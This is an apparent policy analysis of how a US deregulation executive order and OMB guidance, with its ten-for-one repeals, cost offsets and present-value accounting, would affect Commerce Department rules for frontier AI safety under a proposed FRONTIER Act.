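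An agency in a hurry would probably issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Clark says these rules generally need offsets. When the agency later replaces the interim rule with a permanent one, only the change in cost counts, so a permanent rule with the same cost needs no further offsets. If the permanent rule costs more, the agency must find another set of offsets unless the increase is trivial.

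### Rules that Congress requires by a deadline

The exemption for statutory deadlines fits the FRONTIER Act best. Under Clark's definition, a rule is statutorily required only if Congress has explicitly required it and set an explicit time limit. The three rules due within 180 days meet both conditions. An agency facing an "imminent" deadline may issue such a rule before finding offsets, but it must find them "as soon as practicable thereafter".

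The order therefore could not lawfully delay the three rules past their deadlines, and the licensing of verifiers would not have to wait for thirty repeals. The agency would still have to make those repeals afterwards, because a statute that requires a new rule by a certain date does not forbid the agency to repeal old ones.

The order is less strict about cost than the guidance. Section 4(d) lets an agency exceed its cost allowance if a regulation is "required by law", and doesn't say the agency must make up the excess later. Read literally, this could mean the agency never has to offset the cost of the three rules, though the ten-for-one requirement would still apply. However, Clark's memorandum interprets section 3, and OMB appears to have published nothing that settles how the memorandum's requirement to catch up later applies to the allowances in section 4.

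The relief may not extend to "discretionary provisions" that an agency attaches to a required rule. This could cause a lot of argument, because the FRONTIER Act lists the topics a safety framework must cover but leaves the minimum standards to the Under Secretary. A rule requiring every developer to set a risk threshold for help with biological weapons would be close to what the Act demands. If the rule also required two outside teams to test each model before release, OIRA could call that requirement discretionary and ask for offsets before the rule came out. The Under Secretary would reply that Congress ordered minimum requirements and delegated the decision about how demanding they should be. Clark's guidance doesn't say where to draw the line, and the agency has to consult OIRA on whether a rule counts as required.

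Later rules under the Act would have weaker protection from the offset requirement. The Under Secretary would have to review the framework requirements every year but would not have to revise them, so a stricter second version would probably count as discretionary and need offsets. The same goes for the optional rules on report formats and redactions, which have no deadline. The exemption would therefore help the first version of the safety standards most and the updates least, although the updates may matter more because AI models change quickly.

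A deadline does not guarantee a rule, either. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period as in the FRONTIER Act. The law gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose the detailed rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to a law firm's client alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), which lists a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security as one cause of delay. Neither source lists the deregulation order as a cause. But the FRONTIER Act would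 allow only 180 days, compared with the roughly three and a half years Congress gave CISA.

If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, someone with legal standing might sue and get a court to set a new one. Clark treats court-ordered deadlines, and deadlines an agency accepts in a settlement, the same way as statutory ones. The agency could then issue the rule first and find its offsets later.

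The cyber incident rule is also a better comparison for the national security exemption than the chip rules. It applies to companies operating in the United States, its purpose is homeland security, and CISA put it through notice and comment. OIRA's treatment of the final version would therefore be a better guide to how it would treat a frontier AI safety rule than anything in export control.

### Rules with trivial costs

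OIRA may also exempt a significant rule whose cost is trivial. Clark's example is a rule that raises novel issues but has a present value cost of only $50,000, spread over many people or companies. OIRA normally assumes that a rule's costs continue forever and discounts them at 7 percent a year, so $50,000 corresponds to $3,500 a year, which would not pay for one part-time compliance officer at one AI company.

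Clark's figure is an illustration, not a ceiling, so OIRA could exempt rules with somewhat higher costs. The minimum requirements for safety frameworks are still very unlikely to qualify for an exemption, but a rule that only standardised the format of incident reports might qualify. The rule defining a "substantial modification" falls between these two, depending on how broad the definition is.

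Under section 5(c) of the order, the OMB Director "shall exempt" regulations that impose minimal costs or burdens on the private sector, whereas Clark says in the guidance only that OIRA may exempt trivial ones. Because the order's test leaves out costs to the government, a rule that mainly set out how Commerce staff process applications could have a claim to exemption if it cost companies little, even if it cost the department a lot.

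Under OIRA's accounting methods, rules that save the federal government a substantial amount of money might also be exempt. A frontier AI safety rule would more likely increase federal spending, because Commerce would have to hire people to license verifiers and read reports.

### Exemptions that the White House can grant at will

The exemptions described so far all depend at least partly on what a rule does. Section 5(c) also lets the OMB Director exempt any other regulation, or category of regulations, without setting any criteria. The Director must grant an exemption if the White House chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy requests one. The order does not require them to give a reason or require anyone to publish the request.

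A single decision could therefore free every rule under the FRONTIER Act from the order, even if the rules did not meet the good cause condition. The exemption could cover frontier AI safety rules as a category, so later updates would not need separate requests. It could also be permanent, unlike the relief for emergencies and deadlines.

Whether the White House would do this depends largely on how the law passed. A president who had negotiated and signed a frontier AI bill would have good reason to let the rules go ahead. If Congress had overridden a veto, or had attached the bill to a larger package the president could not refuse, White House staff might prefer to leave the offsets in place. They would not have to reject an exemption request publicly, because Clark's guidance sets no deadline for a reply and provides no appeal. It tells agencies to request exemptions before they send a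 rule to OIRA for review.

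## How would the rule's cost be counted?

If the White House granted no exemption, the Commerce Department would need a dollar figure for the cost of its rule, because that figure determines how much the department must save elsewhere. The order's text in the Federal Register contains no formula and leaves the OMB Director to set standards for measuring costs and for handling costs that fall in different years. OMB's method takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but deciding on the inputs is harder, especially how much value the public loses if a safety rule delays new models and how much companies would have spent on safety anyway.

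### Turning yearly costs into one sum

A rule's costs and the savings from repeals are spread over many years, so agencies convert both to a present value as of 2024 to compare them. Clark tells agencies to first restate every amount in 2024 dollars, using the GDP deflator, a government price index. If prices rose 8 percent between 2024 and 2027, for example, a $54 million bill in 2027 would become $50 million. Agencies then discount later amounts at 7 percent a year, so a dollar due in 2030 counts for less than a dollar due in 2027.

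OIRA's assumption that costs and savings last for ever holds unless an agency gives "a specific and credible reason" to use a different period.

Suppose a rule imposes a one-off cost K, T years after 2024. A sum X put aside in 2024 at 7 percent interest would grow to X × 1.07^T by then. The present value is the X that grows to exactly K:

PV = K / 1.07^T

For a cost C that recurs every year, OIRA compares the present value to money in a savings account. At 7 percent interest, a deposit of D yields 0.07 × D a year for ever, so paying C every year takes a deposit of C / 0.07. The payments start only when the rule does, so the agency discounts the deposit back to 2024 in the same way:

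PV = C / 0.07 / 1.07^T

Dividing by 0.07 is the same as multiplying by about 14.3, so a permanent annual cost counts for about fourteen times as much as the same amount paid once.

OIRA illustrates the method with two actions. One is a new regulation that costs $200 million every year, which has a present value of $200 million / 0.07, or about $2.9 billion. The other delays a reporting requirement by a year and saves $200 million once. Spread over all future years, that saving is worth $14 million a year ($200 million × 0.07). The saving offsets the full cost of the regulation in the first year, but only 7 percent of its cost over its lifetime.

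T is zero in this example. If the same regulation started in 2027, OIRA would record its annual cost as $163 million ($200 million / 1.07³), and the present value would fall to about $2.3 billion.

The two formulas give different totals for the same annual cost. For a cost of $50 million a year from 2027, the formula for annual costs gives $583 million. Discounting each year's payment separately, as the formula for one-off costs does, gives about $624 million. The difference is one year's discounted payment. OIRA's published examples use the formula for annual costs, so $583 million is the better guess at what it would record.

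OIRA argues that its 7 percent rate favours neither costs nor savings, because either may come first. That is right when a permanent saving offsets a permanent cost, but the rate matters when an agency offsets a permanent cost with a one-off saving. At 7 percent, the agency needs a one-off saving of about $14 for each dollar of annual cost, compared with about $33 at 3 percent. The higher rate therefore makes it easier to offset the cost of a permanent safety rule with one-off savings.

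### A worked example

The table applies the formulas to an AI safety rule that starts in 2027, so T is 3. The inputs are invented to illustrate the method, and the results are not estimates of a real rule's cost. All amounts are in 2024 dollars.

| Input | Calculation | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost of $100m, once | 100 / 1.07³ | $82m |
| Running cost of $50m a year | 50 / 0.07 / 1.07³ | $583m |
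| Set-up and running costs together | | $665m |
| Value lost to delayed releases, $500m a year | 500 / 0.07 / 1.07³ | $5,831m |
| Total with delayed releases | | $6,495m |

The set-up cost is twice the annual running cost but makes up only an eighth of the $665 million. The delays make up about 90 percent of the final total. If Commerce halved its estimate of the delays, that total would fall by $2.9 billion, while removing the whole set-up cost would reduce it by $82 million.

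For fiscal year 2025, OIRA credited the Environmental Protection Agency with net savings of $485 million, less than this rule would cost even without the delays. If the cost of the delays is included, only the Treasury, Homeland Security and Health departments saved enough to offset the rule.

Official documents could give several different figures for the same rule's cost. A present value of $665 million, multiplied by 0.07, becomes about $47 million a year. OIRA may also express totals in the equivalent of a later year, and for 2027 the $665 million would become $814 million. The agency has to offset the same amount in each case, but a reader comparing a rule with its offsets needs both in the same form.

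The assumption that costs last forever matters more. If the rule expired after ten years, the running cost would have a present value of about $287 million, roughly half the value if costs never ended. An expiry date in the statute would be a good reason to use the shorter period. Expecting AI to change quickly probably would not be reason enough, since Commerce could update the rule as the technology changed.

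The simple formula also assumes that the running cost stays the same after inflation. If more companies began training frontier models and the cost grew by 3 percent a year, its present value would be about $1.02 billion instead of $583 million. Clark asks agencies to estimate costs for as long as a rule has effects, so Commerce would have to forecast how many developers the rule would cover.

Delaying a rule makes it look cheaper. If Commerce put off the example rule by a year, the present value of its running cost would drop from $583 million to $545 million, even though companies would pay the same amount each year once it began.

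### What counts as a cost

Much of the cost of a frontier AI rule would be skilled people's time. Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need, besides their own staff, a third party to assess their risks and an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Unlike fees paid to the government, payments to these outsiders and to verifiers count as costs, because the work takes time they could have spent on something else.

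Clark also counts resources that federal agencies use, so Commerce would have to include its own staff time. Under the FRONTIER Act, its staff would examine applications from would-be verifiers, set up procedures for panels of experts to advise on licences, and build a secure system for confidential reports. Every two years, they would review the thresholds that decide which companies the Act covers. Even if developers' fees paid for this work, Commerce would count the staff time and not the fees.

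Savings that a rule brings to the companies it regulates are harder to classify. Suppose Commerce required better protection for model weights, and developers then lost less money to theft. Clark tells agencies to follow the conventions of their past analyses, so those conventions would determine whether Commerce could subtract that saving from the cost of the security measures. For example, if an agency has always counted medical savings from safety rules as benefits, they stay benefits and do not reduce a rule's cost in the budget. Clark treats fuel savings from energy efficiency rules the same way.

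Commerce has no past analyses of frontier AI safety rules to follow. Losses avoided through better security would probably count as benefits, as medical and fuel savings do, but Clark leaves unclear cases to consultation with OIRA.

### The value of delayed releases

Compliance and staff costs are fairly easy to estimate, because companies and agencies pay them. Delaying a release also causes losses, but these don't appear as payments. Economists measure them as reductions in consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond the price they pay) and producer surplus (the amount sellers receive beyond the cost of supplying the product).

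Suppose a customer values a month's use of a new model at $30, the developer charges $20, and serving the customer costs $12. The consumer surplus is $10 and the producer surplus is $8. If a rule delays the model by a month and the customer has no alternative, the loss is $18. But most customers could keep using an older model. If this customer values the older model at $27, and its price and running cost are the same, it provides $15 of total surplus, and the delay costs only $3. The loss depends on how much better the new model is than the older one, so an agency that counted the new model's full surplus would greatly overstate the loss.

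Clark discusses surplus only as a source of savings. When a rule allows a previously forbidden activity, the agency counts the consumer and producer surplus that the activity creates, minus fixed costs. He also says that savings follow the same conventions as costs, but in reverse. A rule that prevents or delays an activity should therefore cost as much as the surplus it removes. Clark doesn't say this explicitly in his guidance, but an agency would struggle to justify counting surplus gained as savings without counting surplus lost as a cost.

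Commerce would also have to decide whether the delay is temporary or permanent. Suppose a new testing requirement delayed one group of models by a month in 2027, costing the public $500 million, and developers then learned to do the tests without losing time. That loss would have a present value of about $408 million. If every later model were also a month late, and the public lost $500 million every year, the present value of the losses would be $5.8 billion.

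The FRONTIER Act does not require government approval before each release, so any delay would probably come from the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Requiring a two-month test before release could cause a delay, while requiring developers to publish the results of tests they already run might not. Developers may already give the government up to 30 days with a new model under the voluntary testing framework, and time they would have waited anyway is not a cost of the rule.

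Commerce might decide that it could not put a reliable dollar value on the delays. Clark expects agencies to try to value such costs, commissioning studies if necessary. If an agency cannot, its proposal must at least identify the unmeasured cost, explain why it is hard to measure and ask the public for information that would help. Clark says only that the weight of such costs depends, case by case, on their "significance and degree of certainty".

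The example rule could therefore need $665 million in savings if OIRA gave the unmeasured delays no weight, or about $6.5 billion if it accepted the estimate of $500 million a year. Delays costing just $57 million a year would double the $665 million. Clark gives no method for converting an unmeasured cost into a dollar amount to offset, so an official who thought the delays were serious but hard to measure could choose almost any figure between $665 million and $6.5 billion.

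Public comments would probably push up the estimate of the rule's cost. Developers know what their new models earn and have a reason to submit high estimates of what a delay would cost. Supporters of the rule could criticise those estimates, but arguing that the rule would prevent disasters would not lower its counted cost, because the regulatory budget does not subtract benefits.

Outsiders might not be able to see how officials had settled the question. In its commentary on the fiscal year 2025 results, the GW Regulatory Studies Center noted that the government had not published cost worksheets for individual actions. Commerce would normally publish an analysis with a major rule, but OIRA's budget figure can differ from the cost in that analysis. Without a worksheet, outsiders could not tell how much of OIRA's figure came from delays.

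### Costs that Congress itself imposes

An agency measures a rule's cost against a baseline, the state of the world without the rule. If the rule carries out a new statute, the agency has to decide whether the baseline includes that statute. Suppose Congress orders large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Commerce then issues a regulation that repeats the order. The regulation costs almost nothing if the baseline includes the statute, but as much as the frameworks themselves if it doesn't.

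Clark requires agencies to measure the costs of a rule that implements a new law against a pre-statute baseline. Costs that Congress has made unavoidable therefore count against the agency's budget, along with the costs of the agency's own choices. An agency may add a second analysis that covers only its own choices, but that analysis is used for ordinary review under Executive Order 12866, not for the budget.

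Using a pre-statute baseline is partly a return to older practice. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, OMB's manual for estimating the costs and benefits of rules, recommended this baseline when much of a rule repeats requirements that might take effect without the rule, while the 2023 revision was more favourable to a baseline that included the statute. The 2003 edition has applied again since 2025. Clark's guidance goes further than that edition by making the pre-statute baseline the main one for every rule that implements a new law.

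The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the counted cost. Suppose that, of the example's $50 million annual running cost, companies would spend $30 million because of the statute alone and $20 million because of Commerce's decisions. The present value of the running cost would be about $233 million with the statute in the baseline and $583 million with the pre-statute baseline.

A duty in the statute needs no offsets by itself, but once Commerce issues a significant rule to implement it, the cost of the duty may count toward the budget. This gives Commerce a reason to regulate less than Congress would allow. For example, a rule on the format of incident reports that Commerce isn't required to issue might save companies time by specifying exactly what to send, but OIRA could count some of the cost of the reporting itself against the rule. Leaving companies to work out the format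 would add nothing to Commerce's budget total.

Commerce would also have to divide the statute's cost among the three rules it requires without counting anything twice. For instance, the cost of hiring a verifier could belong with the licensing rule, because the duty to hire one depends on that rule. The cost of writing frameworks fits better with the rule on their contents. Clark warns against double-counting when several agencies work on connected rules, and the same should apply when one agency writes them all.

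Updates are easier because, for programmes that agencies renew regularly, Clark compares the new rule with the old one. If Commerce revised its framework requirements in 2029 and raised the annual cost from $50 million to $60 million, only the extra $10 million a year should count, which has a present value of about $102 million.

The pre-statute baseline would also prevent an agency from claiming a saving for lifting a ban that Congress had just imposed. Suppose Congress forbade developers to release powerful models until an agency had set up an approval process. The agency could then describe the rule creating that process as one that allows releases, and claim their enormous value as a saving. Measured against the pre-statute baseline, the approval process would save nothing, because developers were free to release models before the statute.

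### State laws and existing practice

The pre-statute baseline excludes the new federal statute but includes state laws. Because of those laws, developers would already be doing much of what a federal rule required by the time it took effect. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

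California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, and New York requires reports within 72 hours. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) described the Illinois law as modelled on the other two. Illinois added a requirement that an independent auditor review whether developers are complying with their own policies, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. These audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

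The table compares these laws with the main duties in the FRONTIER Act. The last column is an inference about how much new cost each duty would bring.

| Federal duty | What the states already require | New cost of the federal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Required in all three states | Small, unless the federal minimum is stricter |
| Report critical incidents within 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Small |
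| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Required in Illinois from 2028 | Mostly the cost of starting earlier |
| Retain a licensed verifier | The Illinois audit checks compliance only | Nearly all new |

The overlap is incomplete because the laws do not cover all the same companies. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is $50 million over three years. A well-funded start-up with few customers could be outside New York's law but inside the federal one, and more of its costs would be new.

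The baseline should also include what companies do voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any state required them. If a developer would have run a test anyway, a federal requirement to run it adds no cost except perhaps some paperwork.

If state laws already account for $35 million of the example's annual running cost and voluntary practice for another $5 million, the rule adds only $10 million a year. If companies have also already paid $80 million of the $100 million set-up cost, the new costs have a present value of about $133 million, a fifth of the original $665 million.

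Commerce could not be sure that the state laws would last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal law, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). If a court struck down the three frontier laws, some of the work they require would drop out of the baseline, and the federal rule's counted cost would rise. Six months after the order, AP found no indication that the administration had sued a state over an AI law, and reported that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. If more states passed frontier safety laws, the federal rule's counted cost would fall.

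### Could overriding state laws make the rule deregulatory?

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state requirements, so companies would save whatever they had been spending to satisfy the states beyond what the federal rule required. If those savings were larger than the new federal costs, the rule's total cost would be negative, and the rule might qualify as a deregulatory action.

A rule setting the first federal safety standards for frontier AI would then need no offsets, and it could itself count as one of the ten deregulatory actions required for another rule. If this happened to the rule on safety frameworks, Commerce would need twenty deregulatory actions for its other two required rules, instead of thirty for all three, and the safety frameworks rule could count as one of the twenty.

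The table continues the example, again with invented amounts. New federal costs are $10 million a year, and new set-up costs are $20 million. The saving comes only from work that the states require and the federal rule does not, such as separate reports and legal advice about conflicting definitions.

| Treatment of state laws | Saved each year | Net annual cost | Present value, with set-up cost |
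|---|---|---|---|
| States keep their laws | $0 | +$10m | +$133m |
| Permanent preemption, little extra state work | $5m | +$5m | +$75m |
| Permanent preemption, much extra state work | $15m | −$5m | −$42m |
| Preemption for three years, much extra state work | $15m, for three years | −$5m, then +$10m | +$101m |

With these inputs, preemption brings the total below zero only if it is permanent and saves companies more than about $11 million a year. Three years of savings cannot offset federal costs that OIRA assumes will last forever. The three-year case resembles an earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described the bill as stopping states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models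 for that period.

A bill that let states keep stronger laws, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act intend, would lead to the outcome in the first row. Existing state laws would still lower the federal rule's counted cost, but companies would save nothing because they would still have to obey those laws. The counted cost could fall close to zero but not below it, unless the states agreed to accept a federal report in place of their own. If a state later tightened its law, the extra cost would not count against Commerce, because the state would have imposed it.

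OIRA does not appear to have decided whether relief from state laws counts as a saving under the order, so the answer has to come from the texts. The best argument for counting it is that if Commerce must include the costs a new statute imposes, it should also include the costs the same statute removes. Clark's definition of a deregulatory action does not require the saving to come from a federal regulation. Clark also applies the order to some federal decisions to waive preemption and let states regulate. If those decisions can affect the budget, preempting state laws should be able to as well.

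However, the order requires agencies to offset new costs by removing those of earlier "regulations", which it defines as something federal agencies issue, so state laws do not qualify. Clark gives credit when Congress overturns a final regulatory action, but his example is a federal rule, and he does not mention state laws. OIRA could also separate the two parts of the rule. Clark lets agencies combine costs and savings in one action when they are logically connected, but he allows OIRA to treat them separately. If it did, Commerce would have to find offsets for the new requirements.

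Even if OIRA accepted the savings, they might be modest. Companies would keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, because the federal rule would require both. They could not recover money already spent on complying with state laws, and Clark tells agencies not to count such costs as savings. Work that a company would continue voluntarily would not count either. The remaining savings would come mainly from ending duplicated paperwork and any state requirements stricter than the federal ones. The new duty to hire a verifier could easily cost companies more than they saved.

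The net cost might also differ among the three rules. Commerce could reasonably credit the framework rule with savings from preempting state framework laws, but the licensing rule would still add the cost of verifiers, which none of the three states appears to require. Preemption is therefore more likely to reduce the savings Commerce has to find than to turn all its safety rules into deregulatory actions.

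Counting the cost of delayed releases could overturn that conclusion. If Commerce argued that state laws were delaying new models at a cost of $500 million a year and that federal law would end the delay, preemption would appear to save $5.8 billion. That estimate would be as uncertain as a developer's claim that the federal rule causes delays, and OIRA should demand the same standard of evidence for both.

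Two other agencies could raise the question before Commerce does. Trump's December order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal AI reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state laws, as Ropes & Gray explained. If the FCC adopted one, its own rule would override the state laws, so it would have a stronger claim to the savings than Commerce would have to savings from an Act of Congress.

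The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy statement under the same order. The agency argues that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The public had until 31 July 2026 to comment. A final statement could count as a deregulatory action if OIRA accepted that it lowered companies' costs. But a policy statement cannot strike down a state law by itself, and a company that still expected the state to enforce its law would keep paying to comply.

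## Where would the ten repeals and the savings come from?

If no exemption applied, the FRONTIER Act's three required rules would oblige the Commerce Department to finish thirty deregulatory actions and save as much as the rules cost. Clark's guidance lets agencies find these offsets in other ways besides repealing rules. But Commerce would start with very little, because OIRA credited it with only nine deregulatory actions and no savings for fiscal year 2025.

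### Which offsets an agency can use

Clark treats a cabinet department as one agency, so a cut by any part of Commerce could offset an AI rule. The office of the Under Secretary for AI Security would be new and have no old regulations to repeal, so it would rely on older parts of the department, such as the Patent and Trademark Office, the Census Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which regulates fishing in federal waters. If Congress instead created an AI regulator outside any department, that agency would have nothing to cut and would need the White House's help with its first significant rule.

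Agencies can carry surplus deregulatory actions and savings into later years, and neither expires. An agency that finishes twenty deregulatory actions and one regulatory action has ten deregulatory actions left over for another rule. Commerce issued no regulatory actions in fiscal year 2025, so its nine deregulatory actions should still be available.

An agency that cannot find enough offsets may ask the OMB Director in writing for another agency's surplus credits. It must ask before it sends its rule to OIRA, and OMB consults the agency that would give them up. Clark's only criterion is whether the transfer would be "appropriate". If the Director refuses, the agency must find its own offsets or obtain an exemption.

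Some offsets can count toward the ten repeals without saving anything. If an agency proposed a significant rule before noon on 20 January 2025, it can formally withdraw the proposal, remove it from the Unified Agenda and possibly count the withdrawal as a repeal. The withdrawal produces no savings because nobody had to comply with the proposal. Unless Commerce has already used it, withdrawing the department's 2024 proposal to collect reports from AI developers might count as one of the thirty repeals needed for three other AI rules.

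Agencies get credit for rules that Congress overturns, including recent rules cancelled by a fast-track vote under the Congressional Review Act. Trump signed 22 such cancellations in 2025, according to American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), a review of the year's rules by a centre-right think tank. The sponsors of an AI bill could use the same principle by writing repeals of old Commerce Department regulations into the bill. The department would then receive some of its offsets at the same time as its new duties.

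Clark also says that an agency repealing a recent rule generally cannot claim more savings than the costs it projected when it issued that rule, unless it has credible new evidence. The agency's official reasons for a repeal cannot include the need for offsets. If Commerce wanted to repeal a patent regulation to make room for an AI rule, it would have to show that the patent regulation was not worth keeping anyway.

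Offsets can also be lost. If a court strikes down a repeal, the agency has to ask OIRA what happens to the credit. If a court struck down the AI rule instead, Commerce could reuse the offsets for another rule, minus what companies had already spent on complying.

### Combining rules and splitting repeals

The ten-for-one requirement applies to each rule, so Commerce could reduce the number of repeals it needs by combining rules. If it issued all three FRONTIER Act rules as one regulation, it would need ten deregulatory actions instead of thirty. It would still need the same savings, because combining the rules would not change their cost.

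Clark allows provisions to be combined in one rule only when they are "germane both to each other and to the topic of the regulation". The requirements for safety frameworks would combine easily with the definition of a "material modification", because that definition determines when a company must justify a change to its framework. Licensing verifiers is less closely related, although Commerce could argue that verifiers exist to judge the frameworks. If licensing needed its own rule, the two rules would require twenty repeals.

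OIRA can count a combined rule as more than one if it decides that the agency combined unlike provisions to keep its count down. Combining rules could also cause delays, because a dispute about the independence of verifiers could hold up minimum requirements for safety frameworks that might otherwise have been ready on time.

An agency might also try the reverse and split one repeal into ten. Clark tells agencies not to break up a logically constructed repeal to earn more credit, and OIRA can withhold the credit if they do. But agencies also get full credit for cuts that are small to begin with, so OIRA has to judge whether ten short notices are separate reforms or parts of one.

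### What happens at the end of the year

Agencies balance their new rules against repeals and savings once a year, on 30 September. An agency has to state in a Federal Register notice whether a new rule is a regulatory action, but it doesn't have to name the repeals that offset it. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell which repeals offset an AI rule.

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 April 2027, its 180-day deadline would fall on 28 September, only two days before the end of the fiscal year. Unless the exemption for statutory deadlines applied, Commerce would have to explain any shortfall to the OMB Director by 30 October.

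The explanation is a compliance plan that gives the size of the shortfall, the reasons for it and a date for correcting it. The Director must approve the plan and may ask the agency to publish it or to invite the public to suggest repeals. Clark lists no fine or budget cut, and a shortfall doesn't suspend the new rule. OMB has much more power before publication, when OIRA can keep a significant rule under review or send it back.

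### What Commerce has to offer

OIRA's accounting for fiscal year 2025 lists savings in millions of dollars, and Commerce's entry is zero. Commerce's nine actions may have saved too little to show up after rounding, or the department may not have put a dollar value on them. Fourteen of the 28 agencies that finished deregulatory actions that year recorded no savings.

The order required costs "significantly less than zero" for 2025, so half of these agencies, with costs of zero, failed the test if the order is read literally. Yet OIRA did not identify any agency as out of compliance in its accounting. It may have given credit for savings that nobody had measured, or it may have had little interest in agencies that had issued no costly rules. Either way, OIRA seems not to have applied the test strictly.

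Commerce is now planning many more repeals. It has 64 deregulatory entries in the 2026 Unified Agenda, the tenth-highest number in the government, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). If it finished 21 of them and kept its nine from 2025, it would have thirty. It would need more if it also issued other regulatory actions. Agenda entries are also only plans, which an agency can delay or drop.

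Commerce also has 93 entries marked exempt from the order, more than any other department. The American Action Forum could see a national security reason for some of them but found the basis for others "murky" and suggested that Commerce may have mislabelled them. Fishing rules may explain part of the number, because NOAA issues a large share of Commerce's rules, and Clark says that routine catch limits and fishery management plans neither need offsets nor can supply them. Export controls also do little to supply offsets, because Commerce classified even its looser chip policy of January 2026 as exempt and so apparently claimed no credit for it.

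Cost savings would be harder to find than deregulatory actions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted 345 rules in the Agenda with expected economic effects of at least $100 million a year. Only three belonged to Commerce, and none was complete. The institute, a libertarian think tank, favours the order and wants Congress to put its reforms into law.

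To offset the example rule's $665 million cost, Commerce would need permanent savings of about $57 million a year starting in 2027. One large repeal could provide that, but a few dozen small ones could not. Cutting a form that costs the public $100,000 a year to complete would save about $1.2 million in present value. Thirty such cuts would satisfy the ten-for-one requirement for all three rules but offset only about $35 million. Commerce would need about 570 to cover the whole cost.

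Cutting paperwork could still produce large savings if it affected enough people. If people's time is valued at $40 an hour, Commerce would have to save the public about 1.4 million hours a year to reach $57 million. If state laws and voluntary practice lowered the rule's new cost to $133 million, as in the earlier example, Commerce would need to save about $11 million a year, or fewer than 300,000 hours.

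Another possible source is a rule that permits new business. In January 2026, American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) recorded a deep-sea mining rule with a designation under the order. The rule probably came from Commerce's NOAA, which issues American permits for mining the international seabed. If Commerce classified it as deregulatory, the department could count the consumer and producer surplus from any mining it allowed as savings. One such rule could save more than shortening hundreds of forms, though the estimate would depend on forecasts for an industry that barely exists.

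### Could another department help?

Commerce's plans look quite different from those of departments with larger savings. The table combines OIRA's results for fiscal year 2025 with the American Action Forum's count of entries in the 2026 Agenda. The forum listed only the ten agencies with the most regulatory entries. Commerce was not among them, so it can have no more than ten such entries.

| Agency | Deregulatory actions, 2025 | Savings, 2025 | Deregulatory entries, 2026 Agenda | Regulatory entries, 2026 Agenda |
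|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 9 | $0 | 64 | 10 or fewer |
| Treasury | 118 | $128.6bn | 83 | 39 |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | $19.3bn | 95 | 42 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 18 | $485m | 99 | 31 |
| Transportation | 78 | $23m | 230 | 41 |

The Treasury could offset the cost of the example AI rule with about half of one percent of its 2025 savings, but it has too few deregulatory actions. Its 39 planned regulatory actions would need 390 deregulatory ones, and it has 201, counting 118 from 2025 and 83 in the Agenda. Many of the 39 carry out the 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, so the Treasury cannot easily drop them.

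The other three departments in the table with large rulemaking plans also have too few deregulatory entries to match their regulatory ones at ten to one. They can make up the difference with guidance documents and forms, which the Agenda mostly leaves out, but they have a reason to keep the deregulatory actions they finish for their own rules.

Commerce might therefore do best to borrow savings from the Treasury and find the thirty actions itself. Clark treats savings and actions separately when agencies carry them over to later years, but he doesn't say whether one agency can give another its savings without the actions that produced them, so OMB would have to decide.

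### How agencies passed the test in 2025

The government as a whole far exceeded the ten-to-one requirement in fiscal year 2025, with 129 deregulatory actions for each regulatory one and $211.8 billion in net savings, according to OIRA's totals. All four agencies that issued a regulatory action also met the requirement on their own, although the Federal Communications Commission did so with exactly ten deregulatory actions for its single rule.

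The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that these figures greatly overstate how much regulation the government removed. One reason is that they include minor cuts but exclude minor new rules. Of the 646 deregulatory actions, 428 dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents and did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, where binding rules appear. The center accepts that guidance can burden businesses, but notes that every new administration reverses its predecessor's guidance. It also found that most of the 218 changes to binding rules removed obsolete text. The Agriculture Department, for example, took credit for cutting tobacco rules from programmes that Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier.

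The center also questions the savings, 61 percent of which came from the Treasury. Most of the Treasury's 118 actions declared old tax documents obsolete, including one about a provision that Congress had repealed in 2013. The center asks how withdrawing unused guidance could save billions of dollars.

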